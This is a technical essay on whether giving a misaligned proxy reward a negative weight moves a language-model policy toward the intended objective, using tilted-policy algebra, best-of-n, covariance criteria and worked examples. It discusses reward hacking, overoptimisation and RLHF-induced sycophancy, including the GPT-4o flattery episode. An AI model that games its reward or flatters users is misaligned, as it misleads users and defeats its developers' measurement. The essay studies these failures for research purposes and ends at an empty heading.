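# Does negating a misaligned proxy reward move a policy toward the intended objective?

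## What does it mean to negate a proxy reward, and why would anyone do it?

Developers often train machine-learning systems with a reward, a number that rates each output, and adjust the system until its outputs score highly. The reward is usually a proxy for something hard to measure, such as whether an answer is honest, and it can be wrong. Negating the reward means multiplying it by minus one, so that training pushes the system away from outputs that originally scored high and towards those that scored low. This sometimes happens through a coding mistake, but people also do it on purpose, reasoning that if a score is bad enough, its opposite should be a decent guide. That reasoning holds only under some conditions.

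### A chat assistant and its approval score

A chat assistant's policy is the set of probabilities π(y|x) with which it gives each possible reply y to a prompt x. Its developers want correct and candid replies. The true reward, g, would measure exactly this, but nobody has it. Instead, the developers collect human judgements about which replies people approve of and train a second model to predict those judgements. That model's output is the proxy reward, r. The reference policy, p, is the assistant's policy before anyone applied the proxy reward.

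*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this method. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a text, and a reward model was fitted to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model using the reward model's scores, making high-scoring outputs more likely over many rounds of trial and scoring. For matching a style of writing, 5,000 comparisons were enough to make people prefer the new model to the old one 86% of the time. For summarisation, after 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked these summaries very much, possibly because looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy.

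A gap of this sort affected ChatGPT users in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

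This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a tighter definition, in which a Goodhart effect is the collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper describes four ways this can happen. Selecting on a noisy proxy also selects the noise. Hard selection can lead to unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. An intervention can break the causal link between the measure and the goal. Another agent with different aims can exploit the measure. Any of these can leave the relationship weak or absent without reversing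 it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies, then optimised a language model for high proxy scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Aouad and colleagues also give a rule for how far it is safe to optimise. The achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point. Ten times as much data therefore raises the safe limit on movement by only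 a fixed amount.

Overoptimisation alone doesn't justify a negative weight. If optimising a proxy helps at first and hurts later, the remedy is to optimise it less. Errors in the proxy's values don't justify a negative weight either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but picking the highest-scoring reply is still correct.

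### One weight, two directions

If the developers simply maximised the approval score, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from p. It is then the solution to

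maximise over π:  β E_π[r(x,y)] − KL(π‖p)

Here E_π[r] is the average proxy score of replies drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖p), is the average of log(π(y|x)/p(y|x)) over those replies. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π concentrates on replies that p seldom gives. The weight β sets the relative importance of the two terms.

The solution takes one line of algebra. Let C be the sum over all replies of p(y|x) exp(βr(x,y)). Then the objective equals

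log C − KL(π ‖ p exp(βr)/C)

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is the one that makes the second term vanish:

π_β(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(βr(x,y)) / C

The tilted policy multiplies each reply's original probability by an exponential in the proxy score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. No step in the algebra requires β to be positive.

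Some invented numbers show the effect. A user submits a weak poem, and the assistant has three possible replies.

| Reply | Approval score r | β = −1 | β = 0 | β = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 0 | 78% | 50% | 18% |
| Vague politeness | 1 | 17% | 30% | 29% |
| Flattery | 2 | 4% | 20% | 53% |

At β = 0 the approval score has no influence and the assistant behaves as it did before. A positive β shifts probability towards flattery, and as β grows without limit the policy converges on the highest-scoring reply that has nonzero probability under p. A negative β does the reverse, and in the limit the policy gives only the lowest-scoring such reply. The negative weight appears to work in the table because frank criticism happens to have the lowest score there. With a real approval score, many other kinds of reply would also score low.

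Tilting with weight −β on r gives the same policy as tilting with weight β on −r, so negating the weight is equivalent to negating the proxy. The KL term keeps its sign, so the negated policy is still penalized for moving away from p. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels in C. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so readers learn little from β = −1 unless they also know how widely the scores spread.

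### Best-of-n and its mirror image

Nobody can compute C for a real assistant, since the sum runs over every possible reply. A common substitute is best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from p and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Negating the proxy means keeping the reply with the lowest proxy score instead.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a derivation that helps explain both rules. It arranges all possible replies on a line from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and each reply takes up a length equal to its probability under p. A single draw from the assistant then lands at a uniformly random point on the line, and best-of-n keeps the rightmost of n such points. With n = 16, the chance that the chosen reply comes from the top tenth of the line is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Keeping the worst of sixteen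 gives the same chance of a reply from the bottom tenth.

Both rules also move the policy equally far from p, since negating the proxy only reverses the ranking. The divergence from p is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. It grows slowly with n, reaching only about 10 at n = 60,000, the largest n Gao and colleagues used.

A gentler variant, soft best-of-n, draws n replies and picks one with probability proportional to exp(βr). Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use it to pick the highest-scoring replies less often, because their scores are the most likely to be overestimates. With a negative β, the same formula favours low-scoring replies without always picking the lowest.

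Notation varies between papers. Khalaf and colleagues write λ for the weight on the proxy, so their tilted policy is proportional to p exp(λr). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses λ for the strength of the penalty for moving away from p, so a smaller λ gives the proxy more influence. Korbak and colleagues use β for that strength, as do Ziegler and colleagues. From here on, β always multiplies the proxy.

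If the objective is E[r] minus a coefficient times the divergence from p, making the coefficient negative rewards both high scores and straying from p. This is a different problem from avoiding high scores while staying near p.

### Three operations with one name

People use "negation" for at least three procedures, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

A developer can flip the reward during training, so that every update makes low-scoring replies more likely. Ziegler and colleagues did this by accident when a bug reversed the sign. Training changes the model's parameters, and Wahi notes that such updates can produce behaviour that was extremely unlikely beforehand. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Training on a flipped reward can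 thus move a policy far from any reply that people have judged.

Tilting with a negative β at the point of selection changes which candidate reply the user receives, but not the model that writes the candidates. All n candidates still come from p, so when n is small, the lowest scorer will usually be an ordinary reply that happens to score badly. As n grows, the selected reply is more likely to be an unusual one, because more draws turn up rarer replies.

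A reward can also be a sum of several scores, one of which has a negative weight. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this with a reward model that tended to score sycophantic replies highly. They trained a simple classifier on the reward model's internal activations to produce a sycophancy score, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They set the multiple so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward did. Then they selected the best of up to 32 replies and checked, on 300 poems, how much the feedback depended on whether the user said they liked the poem. As the number of replies grew, selecting on the original reward made the feedback more sycophantic, and selecting on the corrected reward made it less sycophantic. The original reward kept its positive weight, and the subtracted score measured a known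 fault rather than serving as a proxy for quality.

### The case for letting β fall below zero

Work on tilted policies has mostly taken β, the weight on the proxy reward, to be positive. Khalaf and colleagues consider a proxy that is always at odds with the true reward, and they advise setting the weight to zero, which keeps the reference policy. This is the cautious answer, and the only one available if weights cannot be negative.

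In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine a reference model with one or more scores and let each weight be any real number. They allow β, the proxy's weight, to be zero or negative when the proxy "may be severely misaligned" with the ideal reward. They reason that a negative β may work better if the negated proxy is closer to the ideal reward than the proxy is. They also show that a version of soft best-of-n handles such weights, with a gap from the exact tilted policy that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In their experiments with a synthetic score, negative weights helped once the score was wrong often enough.

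Negating a proxy reward is a sound idea, within limits. A forecaster who is wrong nine days in ten about whether it will rain is very useful to anyone who knows to expect the opposite. Wang and colleagues work through a simple case with two questions and two possible answers to each. If a model favours the wrong answer to both questions, they call it anti-aligned, and the expected true reward keeps improving as the model's weight goes to minus infinity. If it favours the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to the other, some finite weight generally gives the highest expected true reward.

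Unlike rain, which has only one opposite, a chat assistant's reply has a great many. The proposal also lacks a measure of "closer", and proxies go wrong in ways that have little to do with rewarding the opposite of what was intended. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies and sorted them by type of fault. Some gave the right ingredients the wrong relative weights. Others measured the right concept by the wrong quantity, such as average vehicle speed instead of commuting time, or measured it over too small an area or period. Suppose the designers of a traffic controller want short commutes and gentle acceleration, but their proxy gives too little weight to acceleration. Negating that proxy would make it worse on both counts, because it would reward long commutes and harsh acceleration.

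The approval score has the same difficulty. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a policy trained to get thumbs-downs would produce many broken replies along with the candid ones. User feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it was still positively correlated with reply quality. Is a severely misaligned proxy negatively correlated with the intended objective, or only a poor measure of it?

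## When does a small negative weight improve the true outcome?

A small negative weight on the proxy r raises the average true reward g when g and r have a negative covariance across the replies the assistant already gives, and lowers it when the covariance is positive. The covariance is the product of each reply's deviations from the average g and the average r, averaged using the reference policy's probabilities. It is negative when the replies people approve of tend to be the worse ones.

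### The slope of the true reward

Fix one prompt and let G(β) be the average true reward of the tilted policy. From the definition of that policy,

G(β) = N(β)/C(β), where N(β) = Σ p·g·exp(βr) and C(β) = Σ p·exp(βr)

Both sums run over all replies. Differentiating with respect to β brings down a factor of r, so N′ = Σ p·g·r·exp(βr) and C′ = Σ p·r·exp(βr). The quotient rule then gives

G′ = N′/C − (N/C)(C′/C)

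Dividing p·exp(βr) by C gives the tilted policy, so each ratio is an average over that policy's replies: N′/C is the average of gr, N/C the average of g, and C′/C the average of r. Therefore

G′(β) = E[gr] − E[g]E[r] = Cov(g, r), taken under π_β

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this for any bounded measure of behaviour. The paper takes β to be positive, but no step of the proof depends on its sign. At β = 0 the tilted policy is the reference policy p, so the slope there is the covariance under p, and a small weight changes the true reward by about β·Cov_p(g, r). For negative β, this change is an improvement exactly when the covariance is negative. If the covariance is zero, small weights of either sign have the same effect to leading order, which may be good or bad.

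If we replace g with r, the slope becomes the variance of r, which is never negative, so lowering β lowers the average proxy score. A falling proxy score during training on a negated proxy is therefore evidence only that the optimiser works.

The weak poem from the previous section gives an example, with the same reference policy and approval scores. The true rewards are 8 for frank criticism, 2 for vague politeness and 3 for flattery, which has some value because it cheers the user up. The average true reward is 5.2, and its covariance with the approval scores is −1.84. For β = −0.1, the slope predicts a gain of 0.184, and the actual gain is 0.183. For β = −1, it predicts 1.84, and the actual gain is 1.55. A weight is "small" when the magnitude of β times the typical spread of the scores is well below one.

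*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a formula that is exact at any strength. Let w = exp(βr)/C, which is how many times likelier the tilted policy is to give a reply than the reference policy. Then

E_πβ[g] − E_p[g] = Cov_p(g, w)

Because the average of w under p is one, the covariance equals E_p[gw] − E_p[g]. The first term is the tilted policy's average of g, since weighting the reference policy's replies by w gives the tilted policy's average. The paper assumes a positive weight, but this proof also holds for a negative one. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) proves the same identity in work on steering diffusion models and similar generators.

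Expanding the exponential gives the slope. For small β, exp(βr) is about 1 + βr and C is about 1 + βE_p[r], so w is about 1 + β(r − E_p[r]). Constants have zero covariance with g, so Cov_p(g, w) equals β·Cov_p(g, r) plus terms of order β². Those terms start to matter with a larger negative weight, because w then mostly favors the lowest-scoring replies.

The best-of-n version of the criterion uses ranks instead of scores. Shapira and colleagues show that choosing the best of n changes the average of g by n times the covariance between g and U^(n−1), where U is the share of the reference policy's replies that score no higher than the given one. In the mildest case, n = 2, negating the proxy means keeping the reply that the original rule would have discarded. The kept and discarded replies together have the same average g as the reference policy, so if one rule raises the average, the other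 lowers it by the same amount.

True reward can have a negative covariance with the proxy score but a positive covariance with the proxy rank. Suppose three equally likely replies have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 10 and true rewards of 0, 3 and 1. The covariance with the score is −0.56, because the third reply's large score dominates it, so a small negative β raises the average true reward. But the covariance with the rank is positive, so keeping the lower-scoring of two replies cuts the average from 1.33 to 1.11.

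### Noise and inversion

A proxy can be very inaccurate and still have the right sign. Write r = g + e, where e is the proxy's error, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* calls the preference residual. Then

Cov(g, r) = Var(g) + Cov(g, e)

Var(g) is positive whenever replies differ in quality. For the covariance to be negative, Cov(g, e) must be less than −Var(g). Equivalently, a straight line fitted to predict the error from the true reward must fall by more than one point of error for each extra point of true reward. The proxy must undervalue good replies, relative to bad ones, by more than the difference in their quality. In the poem example, Var(g) is 7.96 and Cov(g, e) is −9.80, so the condition holds.

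Large errors are necessary for this but not sufficient. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the errors must vary more than the true reward does before a flip can make sense. (That comparison needs r and g on the same scale. Multiplying r by a positive constant changes e but leaves the sign of Cov(g, r) alone.)

Now suppose the error is independent of the true reward. Then Cov(g, e) is zero and Cov(g, r) equals Var(g), however noisy the proxy is. The noise makes no difference at larger weights either. Since exp(βr) = exp(βg)·exp(βe), independence lets the average of exp(βe) factor out of both N and C, and it cancels, provided it is finite. The noisy proxy therefore yields the same average true reward as a perfect one at any given β, so negating it lowers that average as much as negating the true reward would.

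What the noise does cost is movement away from the reference policy. For small β, the KL divergence is about β²Var(r)/2, so noise in r makes the same β more expensive. Combining this with the slope, a small movement K in the helpful direction gains about

|ρ| × (standard deviation of g) × √(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between g and r. If the noise has 99 times the variance of the true reward, ρ is 0.1, and the same movement buys a tenth of the improvement that a perfect reward would. That is a poor proxy, but negating it would make things worse.

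Noise and inversion also need different fixes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that tilting by the average of n reward models approaches tilting by the true reward, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work. If the labellers like flattery, ten reward models trained on their choices will all tend to score it highly, and so will their average.

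An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. The best weight for their synthetic score turned negative only when the score's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly what guessing achieves on those multiple-choice questions. Random errors can reduce a score's accuracy to the level of guessing, but only errors that favour wrong answers can reduce it further.

Shapira and colleagues trace one kind of such error to the labellers. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the replies into those that agree and those that correct it. A reward model that can fit the labellers' choices exactly gives agreeing replies a higher average score than correcting ones if and only if the log-odds of a labeller preferring agreement to correction, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply, are above zero.

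A majority for agreement isn't enough for a small negative weight to reduce sycophancy. Suppose labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is superb. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of agreement are about −0.09. The learned score is then higher for correction on average, so a small negative weight would make the assistant more sycophantic.

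### Which replies enter the comparison

The covariance depends on the set of replies as well as the proxy. We can add a fourth reply to the poem example, a string of gibberish with a true reward of 0 and an approval score of −4, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand tries. The covariance under the reference policy only changes from −1.84 to −1.81. A researcher who tests the proxy on a list containing each of the four replies once will find a covariance of +2.8. Both figures are correct, but only the covariance under the reference policy predicts the effect of a small weight.

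Mixing prompts causes a more common error. Suppose users ask an easy question and a hard one equally often, and the assistant adds compliments to its answer to each half the time.

| Question | Reply | Approval score r | True reward g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Plain | 7 | 9 |
| Easy | With compliments | 8 | 7 |
| Hard | Plain | 1 | 3 |
| Hard | With compliments | 2 | 1 |

Within each question, the correlation between approval and quality is −1, because compliments raise approval and lower quality. Across all four rows, however, the correlation is +0.88, so the approval score looks like an excellent proxy. The pooled covariance of 8.5 is the sum of the average covariance within questions (−0.5) and the covariance between the questions' average scores (+9). The second term reflects only people's approval of answers to easy questions.

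The assistant can't swap a hard question for an easy one, so the within-prompt covariance determines whether a small negative weight helps. C is summed separately for each prompt, so a bonus shared by all replies to a prompt cancels. With β = −0.5 the average true reward rises from 5.00 to 5.24, and with β = +0.5 it falls to 4.76, despite the pooled correlation of +0.88. Shapira and colleagues show that, over many prompts, the slope is the average of the within-prompt covariances. The pooled correlation would matter to a developer who ranks a whole collection of prompts and replies and keeps the top tenth as training data, though this mostly selects easy questions.

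Some definitions of a proxy rule out a negative correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy produces, on the reasoning that designers pick a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary behaviour. It counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes the same assumption. If each prompt counts as a state, though, this correlation is pooled across prompts. The approval score in the table easily meets the definition, yet giving it a small negative weight still improves the assistant.

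With real reward models, the covariance between the proxy reward and the true outcome seems to be positive on some prompts and negative on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. If a correction counts as 1 and an endorsement as 0, the covariance has the same sign as the corrections' average score minus the endorsements' average score. On roughly 30–40% of prompts the endorsements scored higher, so the covariance was negative.

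The researchers then checked whether this sign predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by which kind of reply had scored higher, and used best-of-n to select replies from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others. This agreement is stronger evidence because they had measured the signs on a different model's replies.

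They tested only selection for high scores. By the slope formula, a small negative weight should have the opposite effect, making the assistant correct mistakes more often on perhaps a third of these prompts and less often on the rest. Whether that is a net gain depends on the average covariance across prompts, which can't be calculated from that share alone. If a fraction q of the assistant's replies to a prompt are corrections, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference in average score between corrections and other replies, so a prompt on which the assistant already corrects the mistake nearly every time contributes almost nothing.

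### The angle between two rewards

In the simple setting used so far, at least, a chat assistant's reply to one question doesn't affect which question comes next. But a robot's policy partly determines its own inputs, because its actions change what it faces next. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric account of this case.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. A reward function is a list of the same length, with one number for each action in each state. The policy's expected total reward is the dot product of the two lists, meaning the sum of the products of matching entries. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise.

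Some features of a reward, such as a constant added to every entry, don't affect which policy is better. Karwowski and colleagues remove these features by projecting the proxy and true rewards onto the directions in which a policy can move, then measure the angle θ between the two projections. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Suppose training starts inside the polytope, where it can move a little way in any of those directions, and follows the proxy's direction. The true reward then changes at a rate proportional to cos θ, so it rises if θ is below 90° and falls if θ is above 90°. Negating the proxy changes the angle to 180° − θ, which reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, following a proxy at 120° lowers the true reward at half the rate at which following the true reward would raise it. The negated proxy is at 60° and raises the true reward at that same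 rate. If the proxy is at 95°, negating it helps little, because the negated proxy is at 85° and raises the true reward at only 9% of the best possible rate. Once training reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn, and the original angle no longer guarantees whether the true reward will rise or fall.

For one prompt and a reference policy that gives every reply equally often, the cosine of the angle θ is the correlation between g and r. With unequal probabilities, the two can differ. In the poem example with gibberish added, the angle is about 65°, which suggests that negation would hurt, but a small negative tilt helps. This is because the angle weights the four replies equally, whereas tilting multiplies probabilities and so barely changes the probability of a reply that was rare to begin with.

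Karwowski and colleagues also ran experiments on small simulated tasks, mostly mazes and randomly generated decision problems. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one. Two random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so even a proxy that contains none of the true reward is usually at an angle of about 90° to the true reward, far from 180°. This is the geometric counterpart of the result about noise. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Because it rose at first, a small negative weight would have lowered it in all of these cases.

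### Correlations in simulated tasks

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reported some of the earlier measurements of how faulty proxies correlate with the true reward. The tasks were traffic control, setting restrictions in a simulated COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a simulated patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For a given model size, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt saved the policy once less than 1% of the way through training, when it was still close to random, and again when it reached its highest proxy reward. They ran each saved policy 30 times and calculated the correlation between total proxy reward and total true reward.

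Most of the correlations were strongly positive. They were lower for the trained policies than for the early ones but still high, even though several of the trained policies were hacking their reward. Across the four environments, only one proxy had a negative correlation. It was average speed, which stood in for commuting time in a task where cars merge onto a motorway. The researchers noted that negatively correlated pairs showed the most reward hacking, while very highly correlated pairs showed none.

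These figures indicate the slope only roughly. With 30 runs, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation beyond ±0.36 about one time in twenty. Runs also differ by luck, such as how much traffic arrives. Luck that raises or lowers both rewards together pushes the correlation up, as easy questions do in the table. The correlation produced by changes in the policy's behavior may have a different sign.

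Even so, the merging task is the best candidate in the set for a negative weight. Larger models learned to stop the car on the slip road so that it never merged. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car's wait made the average commute longer. A small negative weight on average speed might well get that car moving again, though a large one would presumably favour a traffic jam.

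## What happens as the negative weight grows?

As β goes to minus infinity, the tilted policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the lowest proxy score, so its average true reward approaches the average over those outputs. That average can be low even if a strongly negative covariance between proxy and true reward justified a small negative weight.

To see why, write G(β) = N(β)/C(β) as before, and let r_min be the lowest proxy score of any output the reference policy can produce. Multiplying N and C by exp(−βr_min) leaves their ratio unchanged and gives each output a factor of exp(β(r − r_min)). For the lowest-scoring outputs this factor is 1 at every β. For all the others r − r_min is positive, so the factor shrinks to zero, and

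G(−∞) = E_p[g | r = r_min]

In the two-question example from Wang and colleagues, the anti-aligned model gives the right answers the lowest scores, so the expected reward approaches its maximum of 2 as the negative weight grows. If the model scores the answers to one of the questions equally, the limit is 1.5, because no positive or negative weight can break a tie. The limit can also be very bad if something useless has the lowest score.

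### A refusal at the bottom of the scale

Suppose an assistant has three possible outputs: a flattering wrong answer, a plain correct answer, and a refusal, which the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries. The table shows how often the tilted policy gives each output.

| β | Flattering and wrong (r = 2, g = 0.3) | Plain and correct (r = 1, g = 0.9) | Refusal (r = −3, g = 0) | Average g |
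|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 80.3% | 19.7% | under 0.001% | 0.42 |
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| −0.5 | 47.2% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 0.61 |
| −1 | 32.7% | 59.2% | 8.1% | 0.63 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 86.1% | 0.11 |
| −3 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.00 |

A negative weight raises average g at first, as the strong negative correlation between g and r under the reference policy (−0.94) would suggest. Average g peaks at 0.636 near β = −0.87, falls back to the reference policy's level by β = −1.32, and drops below it at more negative weights.

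The refusal scores four points below the correct answer, so a negative weight β multiplies its odds against that answer by exp(4|β|). The odds start at 1 to 399 and are even at β = −1.5. Making the refusal rarer does not help much, because the size of the weight needed for even odds grows only with the logarithm of the refusal's rarity. If the reference policy refused once in a million tries instead of once in a thousand, the odds would be even at β = −3.2.

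The KL penalty is a weak obstacle too. A policy that always refuses has a KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9, from this reference policy. Gao and colleagues reached a divergence of about 10 with best-of-n sampling alone.

Selecting by rank does much better on the same three outputs, because rank doesn't depend on how far the refusal scores below the others. Keeping the lowest-scoring of 12 draws gives an average g of 0.89, since a refusal appears among the 12 only 1.2% of the time and flattery is almost never the lowest-scoring draw. But as the number of draws grows, this method also ends up selecting the refusal. With 1,000 draws, a refusal appears 63% of the time and average g falls to 0.33.

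### When the gain never stops

If g and r have a joint normal distribution under the reference policy, there is no collapse. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(βr) shifts the average of r by β times its variance and leaves its spread alone. The average of g at each value of r lies on a straight line with slope Cov(g, r)/Var(r), and tilting does not move that line, since it treats all outputs with the same score alike. Therefore

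G(β) = E_p[g] + β·Cov_p(g, r)

at every β. The small-weight approximation from the previous section is now exact, and with a negative covariance the true reward rises without limit as β falls. The estimate of β²Var(r)/2 for the KL divergence is exact too, so each further unit of gain costs more movement than the last, but the gain never turns into a loss.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a different way of optimising, which keeps only the outputs whose proxy score r exceeds a threshold m. For normal distributions, they prove that the average goal value g of the kept outputs grows like m·Cov(g, r)/Var(r). Their proof assumes that the proxy's error varies less than the goal, so the covariance must be positive. By symmetry, keeping only scores below −m gives the same growth in the average goal value when the covariance is negative.

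They also show that the correlation between goal and proxy among the survivors goes to zero as m grows in either direction. The survivors' proxy scores bunch up just past the threshold, so they vary too little to correlate with the goal. A developer who monitored that correlation might conclude that the proxy had stopped working, even though the average goal value was still improving.

Real outputs differ from this picture at the lowest proxy scores. Let h(s) be the average true reward, under the reference policy, of outputs with proxy score s. The curve G depends only on h and on how often each score occurs. In the normal case, h is a straight line that continues indefinitely. In the three-output example, h is 0.3 at the top score, 0.9 at the next score down, and 0 at the lowest, which belongs to the refusal. A straight line fitted to the common outputs would wrongly predict a very high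 true reward for the refusal.

### Four curve shapes

A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues states that as a method optimises harder, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward and a range of methods, including best-of-n and exponential tilting. It allows four shapes: steady improvement, "reward hacking" (up, then down), "reward grokking" (down, then up) and immediate decline. Wahi points out that we can't predict which one will occur just from knowing that a proxy is imperfect.

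The paper considers positive weights. If the claim held for all weights, positive and negative, the behaviour at weights of one sign would restrict the behaviour at weights of the other.

| As β rises from zero, true reward... | Name | As β falls from zero, true reward... |
|---|---|---|
| keeps rising | Improvement | falls, and may later recover |
| rises, then falls | Hacking | keeps falling |
| falls, then rises | Grokking | keeps rising |
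| keeps falling | Immediate decline | rises, and may later fall |

The assistant that rarely refuses belongs in the last row. The second row would be the most useful in practice, because anyone who had seen the overoptimisation curve could rule out every negative weight without trying one.

Khalaf and colleagues also infer the curve's shape from two slopes, which measure how the true reward changes with proxy rank among the very lowest-ranked outputs and among the very highest. For a tilted policy, these slopes describe the curve where β is very negative or very positive, but they don't give its direction at β = 0. Suppose the good outputs all lie around the tenth percentile of proxy score. True reward then rises with rank at the bottom and falls at the top, which the paper classifies as hacking. But the covariance between true reward and rank is negative, so even a small positive weight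 lowers the true reward.

### A bounded reward with three turning points

The claim that the curve has at most one turning point is false. Suppose the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let g be 1 for outputs scoring between 0.05 and 0.15 or between 0.85 and 0.95, and 0 for all others. This g is bounded and non-negative, and the tilted policies meet the theorem's conditions. At β = 0 the average g is 0.20. At β = +10 much of the probability lies in the upper band, and the average is about 0.38. At β = +50 nearly all of the probability lies above that band, and the average is 0.08 and approaches 0 as β grows. The example is symmetric, so the average also rises and then falls as β becomes more negative. The curve therefore has three turning points, with peaks near β = −11 and β = +11 and a trough at β = 0.

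Best-of-n has the same problem if n can be any real number from 1 upwards, as in the proof. With this g, the average dips from 0.20 at n = 1 to 0.19 at n = 1.5, rises to 0.40 near n = 10, and then falls towards zero.

The proof by Khalaf and colleagues contains an error. The slope of the curve is the average, under the tilted policy, of g·(r − r̄), where r̄ is that policy's average proxy score. As a function of r, this product is never positive below r̄ and never negative above it, so it changes sign at most once. They then apply Samuel Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem to conclude that the slope changes sign at most once as β varies. But Karlin's theorem is about one fixed function averaged with changing weights. Here r̄ moves with β, so the function is different for every β and the theorem does not apply. They also make no use of the shape of g, which is a warning sign.

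A safe version of the argument applies Karlin's theorem to a function that does not depend on β. *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures* (2011) sets out the two steps in a different context. If h has a single peak, then for any constant c, h(s) − c changes sign at most twice, and if it changes twice, the order is minus, plus, minus. G(β) − c is the average of h(s) − c with weights proportional to p·exp(βs), so by the theorem it changes sign no more often than h(s) − c, and in the same order if the number of changes is equal. This holds for every c, so G crosses any horizontal line at most twice, first going up and then coming down, and therefore has at most one peak.

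So the single turning point requires a condition on the outputs as well as on the method. The average true reward at each proxy score, h, must have a single peak or a single trough. If h falls steadily as the proxy score rises, G falls steadily as β rises, and a developer can make β as negative as they like without lowering G. In the counterexample, h has two peaks, which allows up to four crossings and therefore up to three turning points.

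The weights must also satisfy a positivity condition. *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (Derbazi, 2025) shows that, for sequences, this kind of averaging preserves a single peak only if the condition holds up to order three, whereas Khalaf and colleagues require order two. With m peaks, the required order is 2m + 1. Derbazi also notes that earlier work wrongly treated the preservation of single peaks as unconditional. Exponential weights and best-of-n weights satisfy the condition at every order, so for these two methods the outcome depends only on h.

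In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues designed the proxy to produce a single peak. They took 60,000 replies to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top scorers, where they reversed the relationship. The true reward rose and then fell, as intended. Real prompts may not give such a simple curve. Even if each prompt's curve has one peak, the average over prompts can have two, because the peaks can occur at different weights.

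The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the weight at which the covariance between true reward and proxy rank is zero. It assumes that there is only one such weight and that it is the best. In the counterexample, the covariance is zero at β = 0, which is worse than any nearby weight. Evaluating a few dozen weights across the whole range, including negative ones, would avoid this mistake with little extra work.

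### Rare outputs with extreme scores

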